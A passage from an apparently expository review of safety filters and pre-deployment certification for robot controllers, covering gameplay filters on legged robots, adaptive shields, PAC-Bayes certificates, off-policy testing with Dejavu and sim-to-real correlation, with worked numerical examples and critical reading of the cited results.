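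The proof assumes that the disturbances stay within the limit and that the robot's state is known. It also requires a bound on the error from treating the motion as linear. In the experiment, the researchers allowed for this error by raising the disturbance limit by 5 per cent. The critic also achieved 100 per cent once they gave it a margin of 0.05, but they had to find that margin by trial and error, and there is no proof that it guarantees safety. All the experiments were in simulation.

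Adversarial training may also never converge, because each of the two networks keeps changing in response to the other. *MAGICS* (2024) presents a training algorithm and proves that it converges, though the proof does not show that the trained policy is safe. On a Unitree Go2, the policy withstood tugs more consistently than one trained without an adversary.

### The gameplay filter on four-legged robots

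Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, brought this idea to real robots. Their filter works with the full 36-variable state, where earlier filters for legged robots had used simplified models. While the robot walks, the filter does the following:

1. It copies the robot's present state into a physics simulator.
2. It simulates the proposed action for one step and the backup policy after that, while the learned adversary pushes the robot.
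3. It allows the action if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance within a set time without failing.
4. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

A simulated run can take longer than one control step, so each decision may have to cover several steps. Checking one simulated future is enough only if the adversary finds the worst case. In the *ISAACS* tests, a similar check wrongly predicted safety in 12 per cent of the states from which the safety policy would fail against the true worst case.

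During training, the adversary could push the robot's body with up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms. The robot failed if any part other than a foot touched the ground. Nguyen and colleagues then pulled on a real Ghost Robotics S40 as it walked on flat ground, and sent it over rough ground that was not part of the training.

| Result on the S40 | Gameplay filter | Critic only | No filter |
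|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a fall, with tugs | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Runs without a fall, rough ground | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Time to goal in successful runs, rough ground | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

The weakest tug that made the gameplay filter fail peaked at 52.7 newtons, just above the training limit. The critic-based filter failed at 40 newtons, which was within that limit. The researchers warn that they couldn't repeat the same tugs for each method, so small differences mean little. On rough ground, the robot took two and a half times as long with the gameplay filter as with no filter.

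On the Go2, the filter prevented a fall in 8 of 10 runs, including all five in which the tugs stayed within 50 newtons. It failed only when tugs exceeded 104 newtons. With the manufacturer's walking controller and no added filter, the robot stayed up in 7 of 10 runs, so these results don't show that the filter was safer.

The experiments also showed that a backup policy can cause a fall. Some backup policies had learned only to avoid failure, without having to reach a stable stance. On the S40, they overreacted and flipped the robot over before anyone pulled on it. A filter that checks only for failure has a similar weakness, because a robot can still be upright at the end of a short simulated run and fall immediately afterwards. In simulation, such a filter led to more falls than no filter when the horizon was short. The version that required a stable stance had no falls at any horizon tested,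 though it intervened more often at short horizons.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared backup policies. One trained with domain randomization withstood forces of no more than 43 newtons from one direction, while one trained against an adversary withstood at least 100 newtons from every direction tested. Random disturbances rarely combine in the worst way. For example, if a fall requires ten independent quantities each to be in the worst tenth of its range, only one random draw in ten billion will produce it.

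The filter depends on an accurate estimate of the robot's state. Engineers can allow for moderate errors by enlarging the failure set and the disturbance limit. Larger errors, such as those from a broken sensor or a person hidden behind furniture, need a different kind of filter, which researchers are still developing.

### Proofs that adapt to measurements

A large disturbance limit makes a shield cautious everywhere, but a small one may not cover the real robot. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that starts with cautious limits and tightens them as measurements arrive. An engineer writes a model with unknown quantities and uses proof-checking software to prove that the shield is safe for any values of those quantities within the stated limits.

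Their main example is a train that must stop before a point e. At position x and speed v, the train may accelerate at rate A for one control period T only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)² / (2B) ≤ e

where B is its braking rate. The left side is the position at which the train would stop if it accelerated for one more period and then braked. If this lies beyond e, the shield orders it to brake.

In an adaptive version, the real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield must calculate the guaranteed braking rate from the lowest plausible θ and the highest plausible φ. For example, a train travels at 20 metres per second with a nominal braking rate of 1 metre per second squared. If engineers know only that θ is at least 0.5 and φ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.4 metres per second squared and the stopping distance is 500 metres.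 If measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.05, the distance falls to 235 metres and the shield intervenes later.

The limits can only become tighter, so new information never turns a safe position into an unsafe one. The guarantee is probabilistic, because noisy measurements could produce a wrong limit. It also assumes the engineer has chosen the right form of model and described the noise correctly. If the brakes weaken as they heat up, θ is no longer constant and the old limits may be wrong. For tracks with an unknown slope, Feng and colleagues let the shield infer the slope near places it has measured, but this requires a known bound on how quickly the slope can change.

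This method suits systems for which an engineer can write a short model. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) uses learning for a similar purpose on the Unitree Go1 robot. Its shield combines laser distance measurements (LiDAR) with an estimate of the current disturbance. The researchers tested it with unfamiliar obstacles and terrain, and with controllers assembled from three route planners and three walking policies. A shield that doesn't depend on the task can protect many policies, but an error in it affects all of them.

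### Moving obstacles and unfinished tasks

When something else in the room moves, a shield needs to model more than the robot. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) tested a Go2 walking through four waypoints while a small drone flew nearby. During training, the simulated drone kept a constant heading and speed, but the real one turned towards the robot at random. When it turned into the robot's path, a filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability let the robot collide. The paper's new filter, a barrier function trained against an adversary, prevented the collision. An external system measured the positions of the Go2 and the drone, so the test didn't include errors in the Go2's own sensing.

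*Shield-Loco* (2026) uses a full physics simulation of the Go2 instead of treating it as a simple wheeled vehicle. It searches for safe footsteps five steps ahead, and each candidate plan takes about 150 physics updates. Even with a powerful graphics processor, it makes only about three plans a second. A person walking at 1 metre per second covers about 33 centimetres between plans, so the shield needs either extra clearance or a faster backup.

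A shield that only avoids failure can also prevent the robot from doing its job. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested shields on a Go2 robot that had to jump a 25-centimetre gap, with 1,000 simulated runs for each shield. The shield that only avoided failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. One that also required the robot to reach the far side often got it across, but didn't protect it after landing. A shield that required the robot to cross, land and then remain safe had a significantly higher success rate. The real Go2 also made the jump with this shield.

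*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains a shield inside a learned simulator while an adversary disturbs the simulator's predictions. The simulator is unreliable far from its training data, so the method ends each simulated run when it strays too far from that data. This avoids training the shield on unrealistic physics, but the shield learns nothing about what happens beyond that point.

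In *FAITH* (2026), a humanoid's task policy trains with the filter already active and receives only the task reward, so training gives it no incentive to trade safety for speed. If the filter finds no safe action, it chooses the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. In a demonstration, a real Unitree G1 recovered from a light push without touching nearby boxes. Its LiDAR scanned the boxes ten times a second and its controller issued commands fifty times a second, so some commands relied on a scan almost a tenth of a second old. The researchers did not measure how this delay affected safety or how often the robot touched a box. They state that discounting and learning errors leave the controller without a formal guarantee.

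## What can a laboratory stage certify before deployment?

A certificate is a statement, proved under stated assumptions, that a robot's performance or safety in deployment will reach a given level with a given confidence. Hsu and colleagues designed their laboratory stage to produce one for indoor navigation. The robot practises there with its shield active. The shield can prevent many collisions, but it doesn't show how often the robot will still collide in a home it has never entered, so the researchers use the results of this practice to calculate the certificate for rooms the robot has not seen.

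### Training many policies at once

The calculation requires a probability distribution over policies rather than a single policy. The researchers create one by feeding the performance policy a list of random numbers, z, along with the camera images. For furnished rooms, the robot draws 30 numbers at the start of each run, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and keeps them until the run ends. Depending on the draw, it may pass to the left or right of the sofa.

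Nothing in the ordinary reward makes the policy use z, so training in simulation adds a bonus:

r′ = r + β·[ log q(z | o) − log p(z) ]

Here r is the ordinary reward, p(z) is the probability density of z under the bell curves, and β sets the size of the bonus. A second network, q, is trained to predict z from the robot's observation o. Its predictions can be accurate only if different values of z lead the robot to different places, so the bonus rewards variety. When the researchers set β to zero, the paths for different z almost merged into one. That version had the fewest violations in laboratory training but failed most often in new rooms.

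For furnished rooms, the simulation stage used 500 rooms with randomly arranged furniture and varied the camera's tilt. The researchers then froze the networks and, in the laboratory stage, adjusted only the mean and spread of each number in z, with the shield always on. The robot could therefore learn to favour some of its existing behaviours, but it could not learn entirely new ones. The most realistic laboratory had 1,000 rooms with professionally designed layouts. Fine-tuning there took 3 million steps, which would be about 83 hours of walking at the robot's ten commands per second.

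Fine-tuning maximizes

expected return − α·KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀, the prior, is the distribution of policies after simulation, and P, the posterior, is the distribution after the laboratory stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from P₀ and is zero if the two are identical. The weight α sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

The certificate comes from a theorem in PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct":

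R_D(P) ≥ R_N(P) − √{ [ KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(2√N / δ) ] / (2N) }

- N is the number of laboratory rooms, drawn independently from a distribution of rooms D.
- R_N(P) is the average score in those N rooms.
- R_D(P) is the expected score in a new room from D, with a policy drawn at random from P.
- δ is the highest allowed probability that an unlucky sample of laboratory rooms makes the bound false. The researchers chose 0.01, which gives 99 per cent confidence.

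Scores lie between 0 and 1. In the safety certificate, a run scores 0 if the robot touches anything at any point and 1 otherwise. In the success certificate, a run scores 1 only if the robot reaches the target without touching anything.

The square root is a penalty for having seen only N rooms. Its first term grows as training moves the policies away from the prior, because a distribution tuned closely to the laboratory rooms may have adapted to their peculiarities. If training shifts the means of the bell curves without changing their spread, the divergence is

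KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σᵢ mᵢ² / (2σ²)

where mᵢ is the shift in the i-th mean and σ is the standard deviation. At 99 per cent confidence and with 30 numbers in z, the penalty is then:

| Change from the prior | KL | Penalty, 100 rooms | Penalty, 1,000 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.195 | 0.066 |
| Every mean shifts by half a standard deviation | 3.75 | 0.238 | 0.079 |
| Every mean shifts by one standard deviation | 15 | 0.336 | 0.109 |

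Even without fine-tuning, a robot that succeeded in 95 per cent of runs in 100 laboratory rooms could be certified for a success rate of only 75.5 per cent. With 1,000 rooms, it could be certified for 88.4 per cent.

Hsu and colleagues use a slightly tighter form. In the standard version, the certified score is the lowest value of R_D that satisfies

kl( R_N ‖ R_D ) ≤ [ KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(2√N / δ) ] / N

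where kl is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities R_N and R_D. For the robot with a score of 0.95 in 1,000 rooms and no change from the prior, this raises the certified score from 0.884 to 0.916. The gain is largest for scores near 0 or 1.

The researchers estimated R_N by running 1,000 sampled policies in each room and allowed for the remaining sampling error. For 1,000 rooms, that is a million runs of up to 20 seconds each. A single real robot would need up to 231 days of continuous running, plus the time to refurnish the rooms.

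### Did both training stages help?

The researchers compared their method with SQRL and Recovery RL, earlier methods whose safety critics learn from yes-or-no labels. Across five laboratory settings, their method had 4 to 77 per cent fewer safety violations during training, and 26 to 54 per cent fewer in new simulated rooms from the same settings. In the realistic rooms, the reduction during training was a modest 23 per cent. The furniture there left little space for a robot of this size, and the backup policy sometimes failed to keep it safe.

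The researchers also tested the effect of removing each training stage, using three settings with plain rooms containing only boxes and cylinders. Without laboratory training, the share of unsuccessful runs in new rooms rose by 16, 8 and 14 per cent. Without earlier training in simulation, safety violations in the laboratory rose by 60, 11 and 65 per cent, because the backup policy was not ready to protect the robot when laboratory training began. The second test used a single shielded policy instead of a distribution of policies, so it does not show exactly how much simulation contributed to the full method.

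The shield's threshold affected the results in both training and testing. In the plain rooms, training with a threshold of 0, which allows the robot to come right up to an obstacle, led to more violations than thresholds of −0.05 or −0.10 and to the worst results in later tests. The researchers infer that a robot with less shielding learns more aggressive manoeuvres. In the realistic rooms, they varied the threshold after training, and the success rate was 67.8 per cent at −0.05, 78.6 per cent at −0.10 and 76.2 per cent at −0.15.

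### Certified and measured results

The researchers compared the certificate for the realistic rooms with results in new simulated rooms and on a Ghost Spirit, a four-legged robot. "PAC-Bayes alone" is an earlier method that trains a distribution of policies without a shield.

| Result in realistic rooms | Sim-to-Lab-to-Real | PAC-Bayes alone | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, certified lower bound | 0.701 | 0.297 | none |
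| Success, new simulated rooms | 0.786 | 0.366 | 0.712 |
| Success, real robot | 0.767 | 0.433 | 0.667 |
| Safety, certified lower bound | 0.708 | 0.304 | none |
| Safety, new simulated rooms | 0.794 | 0.367 | 0.713 |
| Safety, real robot | 0.867 | 0.433 | 0.667 |

The paper's text overstates these certificates. It reports that the bound rose from 0.366 to 0.786 for success and from 0.367 to 0.794 for safety, but the results table lists those numbers as measured rates. Adding the shield and its backup policy actually raised the bounds from 0.297 to 0.701 for success and from 0.304 to 0.708 for safety, which is still an improvement of about 40 percentage points in each.

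In new simulated rooms, the measured rates exceeded the certified ones in every setting. More laboratory rooms brought the two closer together:

| Laboratory rooms | Plain rooms, certified safety | Plain rooms, measured | Dense furniture, certified safety | Dense furniture, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.793 | 0.954 | 0.412 | 0.583 |
| 1,000 | 0.911 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.709 |

In the plain rooms, training in 1,000 rooms instead of 100 gave better evidence of how safe the robot was but did not make it safer. With dense furniture, training in more rooms also made the robot safer.

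A policy with a higher certified success rate can perform worse. In the plain rooms, raising α from 1 to 10 increased the certified rate from 0.876 to 0.896 but lowered the measured rate from 0.945 to 0.934. The stronger penalty kept the policies closer to the prior, which reduced the allowance for overfitting but also prevented some useful fine-tuning.

The robot ran three trials in each of ten rooms in a university building. It touched nothing in 26 of the 30 trials and reached its target in 23. The three trials with neither a collision nor a success were all in the room where the backup policy kept steering the robot away from the centre. If the trials were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the safety rate would be roughly 0.69 to 0.96, so the true rate could be slightly below the certified 0.708. Trials in the same room share the same furniture, so the uncertainty is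 probably greater.

The robot trials are consistent with the theoretical guarantees but too few to confirm them, although Hsu and colleagues write that the trials validate them. The trials show a clear advantage for their method over PAC-Bayes alone, with which the robot collided in 17 of 30 trials. The evidence for an advantage over SQRL is weaker. The robot collided ten times with SQRL and four times with their method. If both methods were equally safe and the trials independent, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight.

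### Does the certificate apply to real homes?

The laboratory stage was itself a simulation, so the certificate uses no data from real rooms. The theorem assumes that the rooms in deployment come from the same distribution as the laboratory rooms. Each environment in the paper has its own dynamics and sensor model, so this assumption covers the floor's friction, the motors and the camera as well as the furniture. The theorem therefore extends the results from familiar simulated rooms to new simulated rooms, but it does not bound the further loss when the robot enters a real room.

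The researchers acknowledge the assumption but offer three responses. They made the laboratory resemble reality by using realistic furniture and layouts and fitting the dynamics and camera position to the real robot. They write that hardware results in earlier PAC-Bayes projects consistently agreed with the bounds. They also believe that a certificate remains useful when the distribution shifts slightly.

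The third reply depends on the size of the shift. Suppose nine out of ten homes match the laboratory distribution, while the tenth has glass doors or stairs that the laboratory rooms lacked. Without further information, the engineers must assume that the robot could collide every time in the tenth home. The guaranteed safety rate then falls from 0.708 to 0.9 × 0.708, or about 0.64. The engineers would also have to know that only one home in ten is different, and they can't learn that in the laboratory. The robot trials provide little evidence about such homes, because the researchers picked rooms similar to the laboratory rooms in furniture and difficulty.

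The certified level is also far too low for a home. Even at the measured rate of 0.794, a robot that crossed a room 20 times a day would touch something on about four of them. The certified rate would allow almost six. That rate is also an average over rooms, so it isn't guaranteed in any particular home. A robot with a safety rate of 0.8 might never collide in four homes out of five and collide on every crossing in the fifth.

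Certifying that at least 99.9 per cent of crossings are free of contact, again with 99 per cent confidence, would require a much larger laboratory. Even if the robot never touched anything and fine-tuning never moved the policies from the prior, the tighter bound would require about 9,900 rooms. Even with this certificate, the household with 20 crossings a day could still expect a contact about every 50 days.

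The researchers concede that a useful bound requires at least a few hundred rooms, which is hard for a university to provide physically. They say it needs this many because it assumes almost nothing about how rooms vary. They expect companies with large test facilities, warehouses or vehicle fleets to be able to test at this scale, and suggest that universities could share robots and automate resets. Engineers could also train policies in a small set of representative rooms, provided they still evaluate the policies in the full sample.

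A simpler alternative is to finish training and then test the policy in new rooms. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the penalty after testing in N such rooms is

√[ ln(1/δ) / (2N) ]

For 1,000 rooms and 99 per cent confidence, this margin is 0.048, compared with at least 0.066 for the basic PAC-Bayes bound. However, PAC-Bayes allows the same rooms to be used for both fine-tuning and certification. Both calculations assume that deployment resembles the sample.

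A certificate also covers only the outcomes that its score measures. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* warns that a policy may still succeed at its task on hardware while a safety assumption behind it fails. For example, an arm may place objects accurately but exceed its force limits, or a robot may avoid collisions but have less room to recover from an error. The navigation certificate counts a light touch on the sofa and a hard collision with a child as the same failure.

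### Certifying starting states or sensor inputs

Other researchers define more precisely the conditions that a certificate covers. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) specifies a region of starting states in the shape of an ellipsoid and draws starting states uniformly from it. Its guarantee has the form

Pr( violation, or performance below β* ) ≤ ε, with confidence 1 − δ

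Here β* is a minimum level of performance and ε is the highest allowed probability of failure. Training and verification alternate, producing a policy and the region for which the guarantee holds.

A simple test can give this kind of guarantee for a finished policy. If engineers run the policy from 459 random starting states in the region and see no failures, they can be 99 per cent confident that its failure probability is at most 1 per cent. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, they need 4,603 runs without a failure. Simulation makes this many runs practical, but the guarantee then applies only to the simulated dynamics. The test also weights all parts of the region equally, so if the failures lie in a small part where the real robot often starts, the real failure rate will be higher.

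*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) also enlarges the safe region step by step during training. In simulation, its safe regions were larger than those from control-theoretic methods, by a factor of 6.14 for a pole balanced on a cart and 224 for a drone. The researchers then ran policies on real versions of both systems, using only policies that had a mathematical certificate or had passed a statistical test. They compared policies from the first and final stages of training, concluded that a larger safe region was essential for successful deployment, and proposed its size as a measure of readiness. A larger region leaves more room for disturbances, but its size doesn't measure how far the real dynamics differ from the simulated ones.

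Engineers can also check a network's possible inputs without sampling rooms. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a separate safety module acts as a shield for a robot that follows written instructions. Verification before deployment proved the module safe for 77.1 per cent of its input domain. This is not the probability that a run will be safe, because the robot may spend much of its time in the remaining 22.9 per cent.

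The researchers tested the system on a Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a real indoor environment. It had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8 per cent without it. The success rate was 61.1 per cent in both cases. A robot that collided in 15 per cent of episodes would still complete 18 without a collision about one time in nineteen, so the trials don't rule out a substantial collision rate. The researchers argue that the proof carries over to the real robot as long as its safety sensors are properly calibrated. Their claim therefore depends less on how closely the rooms match the simulation than on the sensors, which engineers can check in the laboratory.

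### When the policy changes after certification

A certificate covers only the policy and shield that engineers tested, and even a small adjustment can invalidate it. Relaxing the shield's threshold to −0.05 let the Ghost Spirit reach its target in the room where it had got stuck. But at that setting, the success rate in new simulated rooms was 0.678, below the certified 0.701.

Further training raises the same problem. *SafeAdapt* (2026) addresses it by first calculating a set of network weights certified safe on the original task. After each training update on a new task, the algorithm moves the weights back into this set if they have left it. In the earlier example, the robot that had learned to stop at the top of a staircase would keep doing so even if the laboratory had no stairs.

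The proof guarantees safety on the original task, but it does not guarantee that the set contains a policy that performs well on either task. The experiments used small, discrete environments in which the researchers knew the unsafe combinations of state and action, whereas a robot that relies on a camera has no list of these combinations.

If the policy adapts by estimating its surroundings, the guarantee can include the uncertainty in that estimate. In Han and Feng's bound, the real cost exceeds the budget d by at most L times the average error, if the real environment lies within the training range. For example, if d is 10 and L is 4, an average error of 0.5 limits the cost to 12. When more observations reduce the error to 0.1, the limit falls to 10.4.

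Earlier work guaranteed safe transfer from a controlled environment only if the dynamics relevant to safety stayed the same. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* presents a method that makes the policy more robust in the controlled environment, with a proof of safe transfer to different dynamics under assumptions the researchers call mild.

Proofs of this kind differ from a low violation count during fine-tuning, which doesn't guarantee that the policy will be safe after its next update. Daneshmand and colleagues cut fine-tuning time by 46.5 per cent with almost no safety violations, but they measured this in particular runs.

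### Testing a new policy on an old policy's data

Tangri and Calliess avoid the assumption that the laboratory resembles the real environment. Their method, Dejavu, requires a baseline policy that already runs safely in the real environment, and tests each proposed replacement on data recorded from the baseline. The guarantee of As and colleagues, by comparison, covers a training procedure rather than one finished policy. Dejavu proceeds as follows:

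1. Engineers train a candidate policy in a simulator, starting from the baseline and discouraging large changes, and then freeze it.
2. The baseline continues to run in the real environment and records its actions and costs.
3. The algorithm reweights the recorded costs to estimate what the candidate's cost would have been.
4. It calculates an upper confidence limit for that cost. If this is below the cost limit, the candidate replaces the baseline. Otherwise the algorithm collects more data or rejects the candidate.

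The reweighting uses importance sampling. At each step, the algorithm divides the probability that the candidate would take the recorded action by the probability that the baseline would take it:

ρ(s, a) = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Suppose the baseline walks into a room quickly in 20 per cent of runs and slowly in the rest, while the candidate would walk in quickly in 30 per cent. The robot touches furniture in 10 per cent of fast runs and 1 per cent of slow ones. Each recorded fast run is then weighted by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and each slow run by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The baseline touches furniture in 2.8 per cent of runs. The reweighted records give 3.7 per cent on average, which is exactly the candidate's rate.

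This test evaluates the candidate from the baseline's records, without running the candidate or using the simulator. An inaccurate simulator may produce many candidates that fail the test, but it doesn't make an unsafe candidate more likely to pass. However, the baseline must sometimes take the actions that the candidate would take. For example, if the baseline never walks fast, its records contain no evidence about fast walking.

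### How the test reaches a decision

Dejavu bases its confidence limit on a series of imaginary bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the candidate's average cost is below the limit. The algorithm rescales the cost of each run to a number Y between 0 and 1, and the limit to a number m. After n runs, the gambler has

Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁·(1 + λ(m − Yₙ))

where λ is the size of the bet. If the true average is at or above m, the bets don't favour the gambler, and the probability that the money ever reaches 1/a is at most a. Reaching that amount is therefore strong evidence that the candidate is safe. Because the rule covers every moment, engineers can check after each batch of runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

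In one of the paper's settings, a is 0.01875 for the first test, so the gambler must reach about 53 units. If m is 0.05 and the gambler places the largest bet the method allows, each run without cost multiplies the money by 1.026, and 154 such runs in a row are enough to pass. A run with the maximum cost halves the money, and recovering the loss takes another 27 runs without cost.

If every test had the same chance of passing an unsafe policy, the total risk would keep growing with each test. Tangri and Calliess therefore divide a fixed risk budget, 7.5 per cent in their experiments, among all future tests. Half goes to the tests up to the first replacement, a sixth to those between the first and second, a twelfth to the next group, and so on, so the shares never add up to more than the whole budget. When a candidate passes, its test's share moves to later tests, because a safe replacement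 has not used any of the risk budget.

A further 2.5 per cent covers the possibility that the first baseline was unsafe. Under the method's assumptions, there is then at least a 90 per cent probability that no policy ever deployed exceeds the cost limit, however many updates follow. The limit applies to the expected discounted cost, not to single runs.

### The price of Dejavu, and a weakness in the proof

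Each run is weighted by the product of the importance weights at its steps. In the example, a weight of 1.5 at 20 consecutive steps would multiply a run's weight by more than 3,300, so a few runs could dominate the estimate. Dejavu caps the product at about 2.72, but the cap can make a dangerous candidate look safer than it is, because it reduces the influence of runs that the candidate would produce more often. The proof therefore assumes that the product never reaches the cap.

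The researchers measured the share of the weight that remained after the cap, which would be 1 if the assumption held. A formula in the paper converts this share into the largest possible underestimate of the candidate's cost. The last column below shows the result, assuming the share is the same at every step.

| Task | Cost limit | Mean steps used | Share of weight kept | Largest possible underestimate |
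|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running within a speed limit | 5 | 9.57 million | 0.80 | 20 |
| Navigating around hazards | 8 | 8.65 million | 0.92 | 8 |
| Crossing an icy grid | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 0.98 | 1.3 |

The share was below 1 in all three tasks, so the proof did not fully cover the experiments. The possible error is also large compared with the cost limits. The figures in the last column are probably too high, because the share can only fall during a run and discounting gives more weight to the early steps. They also rest on the assumption that the removed weight always falls on steps with the maximum cost.

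Dejavu stayed within its allowed failure rate over 20 training runs on each of the three tasks. Its policies earned more reward than those of the other two methods that stayed safe, SPiDR and an earlier statistical test. CPO, which trained directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the safety limit.

All of these experiments ran in simulation, including the "real" environments. Those had different motor strength, mass and damping in the first two tasks, and a delayed response to commands in the navigation task. In the icy grid, the difference was how reliably the agent moved as intended. The tests therefore show that Dejavu can handle known differences between two simulators, but not how it handles a real robot's sensors and wear.

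The main drawback is the amount of data required. At ten commands per second, the 9.57 million steps in the running task would take about 11 days of continuous operation, though that covers the whole series of tests on up to 50 candidates. Even a candidate with zero cost would need at least 427 recorded runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test. Candidates close to the cost limit need more. Halving the difference between a candidate's cost and the limit roughly doubles the expected number of runs, or quadruples it when costs vary widely from run to run. Collecting the data adds no new risk, because the baseline would be running anyway.

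Tangri and Calliess say the method's main limitation is data efficiency. The test also assumes that runs are independent, that their starting states come from the same distribution, and that the dynamics stay the same. These assumptions may not hold for a home robot, which often works without resets and whose joints wear. The guarantee would need an extension to cover these conditions.

Dejavu also can't certify a first deployment from laboratory data alone, because it needs a safe policy to start from. Engineers can check that policy by applying the same kind of test to its own recorded costs, which took 256 runs in two of the three tasks. But they would have to run it in the real environment before they knew it was safe.

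## How well do tests before deployment predict behaviour in the field?

A formal bound holds only under its assumptions, which are often hard to check. Engineers therefore also run several policies both in simulation and on the robot, and see whether the results agree. The usual measure is the sim-to-real correlation coefficient:

r = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

Here xᵢ is the score of policy i in simulation, yᵢ is its score on the robot, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies. If r is close to 1, policies that score higher in simulation also score higher on the robot, roughly in proportion. If r is close to 0, simulated scores do not help predict real ones. If r is negative, policies that score higher in simulation tend to score lower on the robot. Unlike offline replay error, the coefficient reflects how each policy uses feedback, but calculating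 it requires running the policies on the robot.

Suppose engineers test four policies in the furnished room. Touching something does not end a run.

| Policy | Success, simulation | Success, robot | Runs with a contact, simulation | Runs with a contact, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| B | 70% | 55% | 3% | 6% |
| C | 80% | 70% | 2% | 4% |
| D | 90% | 75% | 1% | 12% |

The simulated success rates differ from their average by −15, −5, 5 and 15 points, and the real ones by −12.5, −7.5, 7.5 and 12.5. The products of the paired differences add up to 450, and their squares add up to 500 and 425, so the correlation is r = 450/√(500 × 425) = 0.98. For contacts, the same calculation gives −0.84. In simulation, policy D reaches the door most often and touches something least often. On the robot, it still reaches the door most often, but it also touches something most often.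 This could happen if D walks fastest and the simulated robot brakes better than the real one.

The *MANIGUARD* tests on a real arm showed a milder version of this pattern, with close agreement on success but almost none on safety violations. A high correlation in success therefore doesn't imply a high correlation in collisions.

The coefficient also does not depend on the overall level of the scores. If every real success rate in the table were 40 points lower, r would still be 0.98, although the best policy would succeed in only 35 per cent of runs. The estimate of r is also imprecise because it is based on only four policies. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.24 to almost 1.

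### The robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues introduced this use of the coefficient in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019). They wanted to know whether the results of a navigation contest run in the Habitat simulator would also hold on a real robot. They placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5-by-10-metre room in three arrangements, scanned each arrangement in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat. Nine policies trained in simulation then made 405 trips in total on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, and the same 405 in Habitat. The real trips took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

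With the contest's settings, the correlation between success in simulation and success on the robot was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded in almost every simulated trip, but their success rates on the robot varied widely.

One cause was that Habitat let the simulated robot slide along a wall after hitting it instead of stopping. Policies learned to press into walls and slide around corners, but on the real LoCoBot, bump sensors stopped the robot on contact. Habitat also measured the length of each slide as a straight line between its two ends, even if that line ran through the wall, so some paths appeared shorter than the shortest possible route.

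The researchers then tested the same policies in 22 simulator settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Simulation and robot results agreed best with sliding off and no random error, which raised the correlation in success to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875. This score ranked five of the 36 possible pairs of policies in opposite orders in simulation and on the robot, down from nine.

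The change in the collision rule clearly mattered, but the correlation of 0.844 probably overstates how well the simulator would predict the performance of new policies. The researchers chose the setting that fitted these nine policies in this one room, and with so few policies the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. The result also depended on the quality of the copy of the room. When the researchers deleted 5 per cent of the triangles in the scanned surfaces, the correlation fell by 23 per cent. Both scores also concern reaching the goal, and a trip could include up to 40 collisions and still count as a success.

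Sliding is still the standard setting for a related task, in which a simulated robot follows written directions through a building. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) ran six published policies on 1,839 trips with sliding on, and again with it off. Turning it off lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav, the best policy with sliding on, fell from 67.5 to 31.4 per cent and ranked third with it off. Only three of the papers they surveyed with results on this standard task stated which setting they had used.

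With sliding on, 38.5 to 56.8 per cent of the successful trips included a contact, and OmniNav again had the highest share. The measured share also depends on how researchers detect contacts. Some software records a contact only when the robot has hardly moved, which misses most slides. For a policy called ETP-R1, this method detected contacts in 6.4 per cent of successful trips, compared with 41.7 per cent in the simulator's record.

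Pham and colleagues also tested a guard that blocks forward steps likely to end in a contact. With sliding on, the guard changed the success rates of four policies by less than one point, but raised the share of trips that succeeded without any contact by 4.1 to 12.4 points. Comparing success rates alone would have missed this improvement. The tests involved no physical robot, and a "contact" meant only that the simulator had cut a step short, so they don't show how hard a real robot would have hit anything.

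### Reconstructed scenes

For robot arms, Li, Hsu and colleagues published an influential set of simulated test scenes, SIMPLER, in 2024. They took policies trained only on real recordings and ran them in simulated copies of set-ups where the policies had already run on hardware. Alongside the correlation, they used a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ { |yᵢ − yⱼ| if simulation ranks i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0 }

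For each policy, this metric takes the largest difference in real-world performance between that policy and any other that simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across policies. It is 0 if simulation ranks every pair correctly.

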